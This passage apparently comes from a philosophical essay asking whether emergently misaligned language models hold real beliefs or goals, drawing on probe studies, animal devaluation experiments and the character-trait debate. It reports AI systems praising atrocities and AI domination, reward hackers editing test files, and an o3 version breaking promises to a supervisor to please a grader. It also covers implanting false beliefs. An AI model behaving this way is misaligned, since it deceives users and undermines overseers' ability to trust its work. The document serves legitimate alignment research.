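If both measurements track belief, they should also agree about individual claims. For the historical characters, they agree weakly. A fine-tuned character stood by about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. For the misaligned model, Sturgeon and colleagues found no such relationship within categories (a correlation of −0.05). They suggest that the lift varied too little within a category to reveal one. That may be right, but the two measurements still don't support each other in the case holists care about.

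The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, which helps to separate these explanations because the training examples contain bad code but no false advice. The model's lift was 0.23 for denial of atrocities and 0.11 for praise of those responsible, so a habit learned from false advice cannot fully explain the results. However, claims that AI should dominate humans moved further from "true", by −0.36, and endorsements of betrayal moved by −0.31. This is the reverse of what a holist would expect from Betley's GPT-4o, which said that AI should enslave humans. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers only 1.3% of the time, so a more thoroughly misaligned model might have moved differently.

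### Whether the probe measures belief

A truth probe finds whatever distinguishes the true statements in its training set from the false ones. As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, that might be truth as the model represents it, or something that usually accompanies truth, such as how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. Many of their test claims are moral rather than factual, and for these they counted the decent view as the true one. It is hard to know what a probe trained on facts measures when it is applied to the claim that stealing from shops is clever. This problem matters less for claims that deny atrocities, which are factual and whose probe scores moved the most.

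Slocum and colleagues found a clear case in which a probe score did not reflect what a model believed. They tried to convince a model of false facts, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method put a persuasive prompt before the conversation. Ordinary truth probes then classed most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, but the prompted model often abandoned the claims when another model argued against them. A high score can therefore mean only that the model is going along with a claim for now. The evidence from the misaligned Llama is more convincing because that model also kept its position when challenged, though the challenge was only two short sentences and not a debate.

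For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a probe specifically to tell falsehoods from truths, including the implanted ones. They then tested it on subjects it had not been trained on. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, even ones that resembled real knowledge on the ordinary probe, and missed only the most plausible. When the researchers examined the probe, they found that it relied partly on a feature for how normal a text is. It may therefore flag a claim that the model represents as odd but does not disbelieve.

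The truth direction also changes during training. The cosine similarity between the probes for the original and misaligned models was 0.58 in Llama and 0.35 in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each model, but a deflationist can object that the two probes may not measure the same thing. They checked this by scoring the misaligned Llama with the original model's probe and scale. The lift for atrocity denial was then 0.48 instead of 0.29, and the lift for praise of the perpetrators was 0.56 instead of 0.27. This answers the objection well as it stands, because those claims did move along the original direction. But they give these figures only for the two historical categories and not for the controls, so it is unclear how much of the larger movement is a general drift.

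The shift measured for Open Character Training depended heavily on the choice of probe and scale. On the same layer of Llama, it was 0.20 with a new probe for each model, 0.04 with the original probe and scale, and 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. All three are positive, which supports the claim that something moved. But the gap between 0.20 and 0.28 is too small, compared with these differences, to be strong evidence that emergent misalignment goes deeper than character training. In conversation, the character models stood by their claims slightly more often. They were also more selective, defending only 13.5% of the false claims that their character would have rejected.

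### What misaligned models say about themselves

Third, an integrated disposition should change how the agent describes itself. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or Betley's insecure code. They then "realigned" the models by fine-tuning them again on correct answers or secure code.

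At each stage, the researchers asked the model to describe itself in four ways. It chose between two words, such as "good" and "evil", placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how well a statement described it. In the fourth, less direct test, the prompt stated, for example, that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used. They averaged the results on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).

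The average self-rating was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 after misalignment and 0.19 after realignment. The wrong trivia raised it to 0.67 and the insecure code raised it to 0.38. Across the fifteen versions of the models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' answers. The researchers had not shown the models any examples of their own behaviour, so the models were not inferring their ratings from such examples.

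The results for the trivia models are less consistent than the correlation suggests. Harmfulness is also scored from 0 to 1 here, and the researchers counted only the worst of ten answers to each question.

| Model | Harmfulness at the start | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | Self-rating at the start | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
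| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

For the full-sized model, both measures rise and fall together. The two smaller models went back to describing themselves as mostly harmless while their answers remained nearly as harmful as before. Evidently, the process behind their self-descriptions can change without much change in the process behind their harmful answers. Vaugrante and colleagues also concede that a model may learn to call itself misaligned as one more behaviour, without examining itself. A deflationist would expect this, because a shift towards villainous text would make "I am evil" more probable.

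Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one fitted it better. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice chose the harmful description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the well-behaved description every time, even though they also gave harmful answers. Given ten attempts at each question, the legal model gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions, the security model to 97% and the insecure-code model to 65%.

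The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when it was harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. Each pair contained one harmless and one harmful answer, so a model could produce either pattern by favouring one kind of answer, without recognising its own.

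The insecure-code model's hostility could still be its own. Many bullies think of themselves as fair, and their bullying is still theirs. A holist could add that a malicious model would have good reason to pretend to be harmless. But if admitting malice and denying it both count as evidence of malice, then asking the model to describe itself is not a test. It is reasonable to treat self-description as poor evidence both for and against integration.

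The split is also evidence against a simple version of the deflationary reply, that a single feature produces both the harmful answers and the self-descriptions. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. A deflationist would have to say that training moves several features, by amounts that depend on the dataset.

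### Evidence from written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader can see whether a harmful answer follows from a harmful premise. This seems to give a more direct view of the connections that holists look for, although the altered weights produce the reasoning as well as the answer.

Slocum and colleagues studied written reasoning in a Qwen model after fine-tuning it on invented documents that presented false facts as true. They told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions, and let it reason for progressively longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. The extra reasoning did not consistently weaken the false beliefs. In one case the model wrote that 350°F is the usual advice for baking a cake but still settled on 450°F. It rarely reversed a position it had taken early on, whether true or false. The model did use the implanted facts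 in its reasoning, which is one mark of a belief, but much of that reasoning defended a conclusion it had already reached.

In the same study, a Llama model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked the model to find the errors in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A claim that affects a model's reasoning on one kind of question may therefore not affect it on another.

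A model's later explanation of its answer can also differ from the reasoning that led to the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested how models respond to artificial examples of clearly misaligned reasoning. The models could act on that reasoning while giving explanations that looked aligned. This suggests that written reasoning can affect what a model does, and it is a reason to study the reasoning directly instead of asking the model to explain itself. The result does not show that a misaligned model would produce such reasoning on its own.

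### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The K2 example suggests how to tell a belief from a habit of giving wrong answers. Asked where the tallest mountain is, someone who believes it is K2 will say that it is in Asia, which is true, and on the border of Pakistan and China, which is false but follows from the belief. A model with a habit of wrong answers should get the continent wrong too, and has no particular reason to name Pakistan and China. Questions like this would show how much of the 82% reflects reasoning from the claim.

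The dispute between holists and deflationists needs a harder test. In the existing experiments, the false claim is already in the conversation, so the model may simply be producing more text like it. Researchers could instead use Slocum's method to teach a misaligned model an invented fact, such as that if the official death toll of a particular massacre is wrong, a certain archive forged all its documents, including land deeds. Then, in a new conversation that doesn't mention the massacre, they would ask whether a farmer can rely on a deed from that archive.

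If the model's denial of the massacre works as a belief, the model should combine it with the invented fact and warn the farmer that the deed may be a forgery. If the training only made denials more likely when atrocities come up, the model should have no special reason to doubt the deed. The question isn't toxic and need not resemble the training data, so neither spillover between features nor distance from that data predicts a warning. The researchers would need to ask the original model the same question with the same invented fact. They would also need to test a model that had learned an equally false but harmless claim, to confirm that it can make this kind of inference.

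A warning about the deed would be strong evidence of the inferential connection that Stich required of beliefs. It would not yet show a motive, since a person can believe terrible things about the past without wanting any particular outcome.

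## Checking for a goal behind the behaviour

Behaviour with a goal behind it changes when the outcome loses its value, when the action stops producing the outcome, or when a better means turns up. A tendency without a goal can be just as widespread, but these changes don't affect it. For example, a man who wants to hurt his neighbour and a man who simply swears a lot may shout the same things over the fence for years. If the neighbour goes deaf, the first man will look for another way to hurt him, perhaps by letting down his tyres, while the second will go on swearing.

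*Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives psychologists' two criteria for goal-directed behaviour. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of how an action leads to its consequences, and the individual must want those consequences at the moment of choice. Researchers can vary the knowledge and the wanting separately.

It is easy to name the wrong goal if the situation never changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. Throughout training, the agent behaved exactly as if it wanted the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

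### Outcome devaluation

The standard test dates from 1981, when Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with hungry rats. Psychologists call it outcome devaluation. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual form:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
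2. With no lever present, the experimenter gives the rat pellets and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few such pairings the rat refuses the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days and goes on liking the pellets.
3. Both groups get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.
4. The experimenter compares how often the two groups press.

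The third step withholds pellets because a rat that received a disgusting pellet after each press could learn from the taste to stop pressing. Without pellets, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are nasty. If the rats that fell ill press less than the control group, their pressing was goal-directed. If they press as much as the control group, even though they would refuse to eat the pellets, their pressing was a habit.

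Practice can turn an action into a habit, but the amount of practice doesn't reliably predict whether it will. Bouton reports that rats pressing a lever through long sessions form a habit after about 360 rewards. When pellets were available only during a 30-second tone, pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. In that experiment, habit formation depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats that could earn a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn one during only half of the tones did not, although both groups got the same number of rewards. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* also notes many studies in which actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. So we should not expect the length of a fine-tuning run to show whether it installed a habit.

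Heyes and Dickinson proposed criteria of this kind for explaining an animal's behaviour by a belief and a desire in a 1990 article on the intentionality of animal action. Devaluation tests the desire. To test the belief, an experimenter has to change what the action achieves. Wayne Hershberger did this with chicks in 1986. A food bowl moved away from each chick twice as fast as the chick approached, and came nearer if the chick walked away. The chicks kept running towards it. They presumably wanted the food, but their running did not depend on whether it brought the food closer.

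In the same article, Heyes and Dickinson stressed the practical value of their criteria over their logical force, because nobody can test a single belief in isolation. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the same point about desires, arguing that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks. A rat that keeps pressing a lever may no longer want the pellets but believe that the lever now delivers something else.

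A test can mistake a habit for a goal-directed action, or the reverse. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that when an experiment with people fails to devalue the outcome properly, goal-directed actions look like habits, because participants who still want the reward have no reason to stop. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, warn that a failed devaluation test is not enough to prove a habit, and they also look for positive evidence that a cue controls the response. Deflationists have some evidence of this kind, since hostility fades with distance from the training data, but they would also need more than a failed test for a goal.

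### Whether goals or habits carry over to new places

The same line of research also tested whether behaviour spreads across contexts. In *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, Thrailkill and Bouton (2014) trained rats to press a lever in one box and tested them in another. Habitual pressing weakened in the new box, while goal-directed pressing carried over. Bouton describes later experiments from the same laboratory in which rats kept pressing in a new box after forming a habit in the old one. But their pressing was sensitive to devaluation again, so the rats had gone back to working for the pellet.

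This is encouraging for holists. If models are like rats in this respect, a disposition that appears in many contexts is more likely to be goal-directed than one tied to a single context. But the rats' goal-directed behaviour was compared with a habit triggered by a particular box. The spread of a disposition had already made separate reflexes a very unlikely explanation, and the remaining alternative to a motive was a general shift in something like tone. The rats had nothing like that. An accent would be a closer comparison, and it seems unlikely to carry over less well than a goal, but testing this would require an animal that had something like one.

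Some of the behaviour seen in models resembles the rats' habits more than their actions. Dubiński and colleagues describe a GPT-4.1 model that had learned to write insecure code under an instruction to be evil. It gave few misaligned answers to the standard questions, but more when a prompt merely told it that it writes insecure code.

A narrow disposition does not have to be a habit. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* reports that devaluation had less effect on rats in a place where they were used to eating junk food, and that a sound associated with ordinary chow partly restored the effect. The same animal can therefore be goal-directed in one situation and not in another. Hurley argues that an animal may have reasons that apply only in one context and are still its own, provided it can make mistakes about them and they connect with one another.

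### Translating the test for a language model

A holist first has to name the outcome the model supposedly wants, say, harm to the people the insecure-code model talks to. Changing the value of that outcome is the hardest part, because no equivalent of lithium chloride will put a model off harm. The value is easier to change if the harm serves some further aim. If the model harms people because it wants AI systems to rule, it has no reason to harm a user who is campaigning for AI rule, and good reason to help them.

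Changing the effect of the model's words is simpler. A user might always do the opposite of what a chatbot recommends, so that only good advice would hurt him. This puts the model in the same position as Hershberger's chicks. Researchers could also make harm require more effort, for instance by letting the model give an ordinary answer at once but making it take several extra steps to do damage.

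| Change | If there is a goal | If training shifted general features |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome loses its value: the user is campaigning for AI rule | The model helps this user | The model is as hostile as usual |
| The usual means fails: the user does the opposite of what the model recommends | The model recommends the better option | The model still recommends the worse option |
| Harm takes several extra steps | The model takes them when the harm is great enough | The model takes them only where the text makes such steps likely |

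An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how the second of these tests might turn out. A user describes two bottles, one of which clearly contains poison, and asks which to drink from. The model must name one. Researchers run 200 conversations with an ordinary user, who follows the advice, and 200 with a contrary user, who always drinks from the other bottle, according to a note in the prompt. They test both the fine-tuned model and a benign control.

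| | Benign control | Fine-tuned model that aims at harm | Fine-tuned model with a general shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user: model names the poison | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Contrary user: model names the poison | 180 | 130 | 184 |
| Contrary user drinks the poison | 20 | 70 | 16 |

A helpful model should name the poison to a contrary user, who will then drink from the safe bottle. The control does this in 180 of 200 conversations. With ordinary users, fine-tuning causes 56 extra poisonings under either explanation. With contrary users, it causes 50 extra poisonings if the model aims at harm, but prevents four if the training only made dangerous recommendations more likely. The 50 extra poisonings are a rise of 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about four points, so chance would not explain them.

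A habit of giving wrong answers, however, might also explain harm to a contrary user. The right answer for him is the poison, so a model that works out the right answer and then gives the other one would hurt him. This is realistic, because the misaligned Llama insisted that K2 is the tallest mountain. Researchers would therefore need questions on which a mistake hurts nobody, such as which bottle is larger. A model with this habit should get these wrong too, while a model that aims at harm should do as well as the control.

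A pass would be more informative than a failure. With the invented figures used earlier for a model that must be polite to get what it wants, a pass raises the probability of a motive from 53% to about 93%, while a failure lowers it only to about 32%. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the reason: a system that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. If the control copes with nine contrary users in ten, the reasoning is probably not too hard for the fine-tuned model, and a failure should be stronger evidence against a motive.

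A model might pass this test by reproducing a pattern from its training text, since novels and films are full of villains who turn polite when politeness serves them. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this the extrapolation explanation. For a state that fine-tuning has put into a model's weights, they propose comparing the fine-tuned model with a "told copy", which is the original model with the training examples placed in its prompt and no further training. If the told copy treats contrary users in the same way, then reading the examples is enough to produce the result, and training need not have produced anything more. They reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none of those on text-trained machines had ruled out this explanation with a forecast or a told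 copy.

Schulz and Scheuber also describe a machine version of the devaluation experiment, intended for studying compulsive behaviour. Two identical copies of an agent, one trained briefly and the other at length, earn rewards for responding to cues. The experimenter then sets the reward to zero in a separate phase, or tells the agents that the reward is worthless, and tests them without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour alone to be inconclusive, because a network can solve a simple task in many ways. It is more informative to silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response, if one can be found. If an overly strong habit caused the problem, the agent should then start taking the outcome's value into account again.

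### What researchers have tested so far

No published experiment seems to have tested an emergently misaligned model in this way. In some related work, the experimenter supplies the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, measures how far models use their abilities towards a given goal, but does not test whether training has given them a goal that nobody assigned.

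The closest test concerns reward hacking. Models that learn by reinforcement may come to aim at the approval of the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents, using the method of Slocum and colleagues. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, the measure is

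gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and a model that follows users has a negative one. The two copies read different accounts of who wants which style, but each read about as much in favour of comprehensions as in favour of loops, so the result cannot come from one style being near something good in representation space.

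Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. Averaged over three comparisons, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it was 15 against 2. Nothing in the documents was about editing test files, so a narrow habit of doing so would not explain the increase.

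They also applied the method to honesty, using copies of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early copy, the rates were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late copy broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

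This is much better evidence of a goal than the spread of hostile answers. The late o3 kept or broke its word depending on which would earn approval, just as a rat with a goal should press a lever or not depending on what it brings. But the experiment varies only the belief. It doesn't test whether the model would stop caring about graders if approval became worthless to it, and a model that had learned to follow graders' rules without wanting anything from them could show the same gap. The o3 results also come from a single training run, most of the tasks were short pieces of programming, and a null result could mean only that the documents had not worked. Højmark and colleagues did not check whether the reward hackers had become hostile, so even if these models want approval, that would not explain remarks about enslaving humanity.

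Using ordinary models, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, varied how much the model valued an outcome and kept its beliefs the same. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model ranked high, and the other named one it ranked low.

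The models did not try harder for outcomes they preferred. Judges who could not see the outcomes picked the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could have done better, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and the appeal had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also took some account of the sponsor, since entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Perhaps they did not believe that a sponsor existed. Even so, it would be a mistake to infer that the prospect of AI rule motivates a model just because it consistently speaks in favour of AI rule.

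*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) discusses an experiment that points the other way, in which researchers gave models a function for ending the conversation. The models were more likely to use it in conversations that, by their own reports, made them less happy. The researchers compared this with an animal's attempts to escape. The review cautions that the models may simply have learned which topics are appropriate. It adds that the researchers did not change any internal state to see whether use of the function changed with it, and did not provide a matching function for prolonging pleasant conversations.

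Researchers can also measure commitment to a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a test in which a player can persist with a goal or abandon it for another. The indifference point is the value of abandoning at which the player does either equally often. It is 0 for a perfect player, above 0 for one who persists too long and below 0 for one who gives up too soon. GPT-5 persisted longer than people did. A similar measure could show how much a misaligned model would give up to do harm, though persisting too long can also be a sign that behaviour no longer responds to its outcome.

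### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) approaches goals through the consistency of a model's mistakes. It divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, which one would expect from a system pursuing the wrong objective. Variance is inconsistency between attempts. The share of error due to variance measures how incoherent the mistakes are. In a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger, which would make their failures more like industrial accidents than the result of scheming.

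For emergent misalignment, the formula can unexpectedly count hostility as mostly inconsistency. Suppose a question draws a hostile answer one time in five. If a hostile answer scores 1 and a harmless answer scores 0, where 0 is correct, the average is 0.2 and the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, which is 80% of the error.

Low consistency counts somewhat against a strong and constant aim to harm, but it does not rule out a weak aim that the model's ordinary helpfulness usually overrides. High consistency would not establish an aim either, since a model that answered every question with the same insult would be perfectly consistent whether or not it aimed to harm.

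### Whether the pattern is all there is to a goal

Some philosophers would object that having a goal consists in behaving in the right pattern, so there is nothing hidden behind the behaviour to look for. Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind, known as interpretationism, in his 1991 article *Real Patterns*. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as having them. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, counts him among the most influential advocates of describing animals in these terms.

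Dennett uses compression to tell real patterns from imagined ones. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. "Black and white squares alternate" is shorter than a list of the 64 squares on a chessboard, and the pattern is still there if three squares are the wrong colour.

Hostile answers to questions about wishes, money and marriage form a real pattern by this standard. But "this model often talks like a villain" describes that pattern completely, and adding "this model wants to hurt people" predicts nothing more about those answers. In the invented experiment with the bottles, however, a description of how the model talks needs an exception for contrary users, because the model names the poison to them less often than the control does. "It wants the user to drink the poison" covers both groups without an exception. Bennett (1990), in *How is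 Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, similarly holds that we can justify attributing beliefs and desires to an animal only by what this explains, and that we need to study classes of situations because nobody can interpret a single episode.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) that to believe something is to fit, well enough, a stereotype made up of many dispositions. A woman who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there if she wants one, say so if asked, feel surprised if the shelf is empty, and conclude that her guests will have something to drink. He later extended the approach to other attitudes. People can fit a stereotype in some respects and not in others, and Schwitzgebel thinks there may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether they have the attitude.

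The stereotype of someone who wants to hurt people includes much more than unkind remarks. Such a person also looks for opportunities, makes some sacrifices, changes methods when one fails, and is pleased by success. Nobody knows whether the parts about feeling apply to a language model. The insecure-code model makes unkind remarks in a great many contexts, which fits one part of the stereotype. Remarks in another hundred contexts would only add more instances of that part, and on Schwitzgebel's account the model would still be far from a clear case of wanting harm.

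Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no pattern of behaviour is enough to show that a system is intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins like the one it is having and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence, because the programmers had done all the thinking. It could also pass the test with the contrary user if somebody had written down the right replies. So for Block, whether a system has a goal depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

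Block's argument requires only that such a machine be conceivable, so it isn't refuted by the common reply that the machine would be too large to exist. If each turn allowed only ten sensible replies, a conversation of 100 turns would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A language model has nothing like that much storage, and it can answer questions that nobody has asked before. But the extrapolation explanation raises a practical version of Block's worry, since a model may have been trained on enough text about villains to extrapolate how one would behave. Someone who accepts his argument should use situations unlike any in the training text, and should also intervene on the model's activations, as Schulz and Scheuber suggest.

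Even someone who rejects Block's argument cannot infer a goal from the breadth of a disposition alone. Block's machine could store a hostile reply to every possible question, which would make its hostility as widespread as a disposition can be. Dennett would still have no reason to say that the machine wanted to hurt anyone, unless it gave friendly replies where those would do more damage.

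## Interpreting the contexts where the behaviour does not appear

A disposition can appear in every context without any goal behind it. Can a disposition that appears in only a few contexts still be the agent's own? The question matters because a fine-tuned model may turn hostile in some contexts and behave well in others, and someone then has to decide what the good behaviour means. Psychologists have argued about similar inconsistencies in people for almost a century, often about honesty.

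### Children who cheat in one place and not another

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. They published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism* puts the number of children at over 8,000. Depending on the test, they could peep at the answers, ask a friend, exaggerate their sports results or keep money that wasn't theirs. Few children were honest or dishonest throughout. A boy who copied answers might leave the money alone, and the average correlation between behaviour in one situation and another was only 0.23.

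Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that, for honesty and the other traits psychologists had studied, the correlation between a trait's supposed signs in different situations rarely exceeded 0.30. The view that circumstances explain behaviour better than broad traits became known as situationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, few psychologists today would accept the claims made at the height of that movement, but Gilbert Harman and John Doris brought the argument into philosophy around 2000.

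Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, argues against the idea that a good person can be relied on to behave well even under heavy pressure. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he recommends giving up broad traits such as honesty and bravery but keeping what he calls local traits, which are tied to particular circumstances. Someone might be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends but not especially brave anywhere else. If Doris is right, a holist who expects a model's hostility to appear everywhere before it counts as the model's own is asking for more consistency than people have.

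### Adding up situations

The low correlations are compatible with stable differences between children. Suppose a child's score in each situation is the sum of a part that is the same in every situation and a part specific to that situation. If the scores in each situation have a variance of 1 and the average correlation between situations is *r*, the shared part contributes *r* to the variance and the specific part contributes 1 − *r*.

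Now add up the scores from *k* situations. The shared parts all push the total the same way, so their variance grows with *k*². The peculiar parts partly cancel out, so theirs grows only with *k*. The shared part's proportion of the total variance is called the reliability of the total:

reliability = k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine situations and an average correlation of 0.23, this gives

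(9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73

A child's total over nine situations should therefore correlate at about 0.73 with the same child's total over nine more situations of the same kind. By the same assumptions, it should correlate at only about 0.41 with the child's behaviour in any single new situation. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides of the debate were right, because traits predict single acts poorly but predict a person's typical behaviour over long periods very well.

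The 0.73 shows that the children differed in something stable that affected their cheating in many situations, but not that this was a concern for honesty. Children who find schoolwork easy have less reason to cheat on any test, and timid children may worry about getting caught wherever they are. Either difference would produce positive correlations, and testing the children in fifty situations would measure the difference more precisely without revealing which one it was. The same limit applies to a model's total score for misalignment.

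The low correlations also mean that one exception is weak evidence against a disposition. A basically honest child will sometimes cheat, and a model that gives a hostile answer one time in five will sometimes give a run of harmless ones. Ten answers in a new context have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of containing no hostile answer even if the disposition is unchanged. With fifty answers, the chance falls to about one in 70,000. Researchers need enough answers to establish that the behaviour is less common in a context before they try to explain why.

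### Stable patterns of exceptions

Mischel later came to think that the exceptions were part of a person's character. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he studied children at a summer camp and recorded how each child behaved in several kinds of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average but have opposite patterns. One might lash out when teased but take warnings calmly, while the other might put up with teasing but shout at adults who warned them.

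To find out whether these patterns were stable, the researchers adjusted for how children typically behaved in each situation, then worked out each child's pattern separately from two different sets of occasions. In their 1994 results, the two patterns for verbal aggression had an average correlation of a little under 0.5. Mischel and Shoda described such patterns as if-then profiles, such as "*if* another child teases him, *then* he shouts."

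A boy who shouts at children who tease him and never at adults is consistent if he minds losing face only in front of other children. But a stable if-then pattern alone does not show that he minds anything. Reflexes can also produce such a pattern, as when someone jumps at loud bangs but not at whistles.

Philosophers who defend character traits have also questioned which situations count. Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the experimental data but argues that the situations did not adequately test the traits. Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, objects that the experiments look for dispositions that work independently of one another and of how people reason. For example, a girl who lets a friend copy her answers may be thinking about loyalty, but the experimenter will record only that she cheated.

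Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, adds that stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings can temporarily stop people from recognising moral reasons or acting on them. They may still have the trait but be unable to show it. All three replies make claims about character harder to refute, and someone could abuse them by dismissing every unfavourable result as a bad test. To prevent that, researchers have to say beforehand where the trait should appear.

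### A commitment to one person

Some commitments can be expected to appear in very few situations. Imagine a woman who is curt with her colleagues, forgets her friends' birthdays and gives nothing to charity, but who takes two buses every Sunday to visit her brother in prison. When the drivers go on strike she borrows a car, and when the prison changes its visiting day she changes her shifts. She has taught herself how parole hearings work. An observer who watched her at random moments in the week would probably see no sign of this devotion, yet it is hard to think of anything more her own.

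A person can also be committed to a particular activity. A carpenter may be late with his taxes and careless about his health, and still take apart a nearly finished drawer because one joint is a millimetre out. This care need not extend to anything he does outside the workshop.

A holist could reply that the sister's devotion is not narrow, since it affects her work shifts, her savings and what she reads. This is true, and it refines the holist's position. Her devotion is integrated because it affects whatever bears on her brother, however small a part of her life that is. A disposition can therefore belong to an agent without appearing in arbitrary contexts. A holist should expect a disposition to appear where its object is at stake, and has no reason to expect the sister's devotion to appear at a dinner party where nobody mentions her brother.

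A language model could in principle have an aim that concerns only one kind of user or task. Good behaviour on a thousand unrelated questions would therefore not show that its bad behaviour in the remaining cases was a reflex rather than the result of such an aim.

### Attitudes that respond to only some reasons

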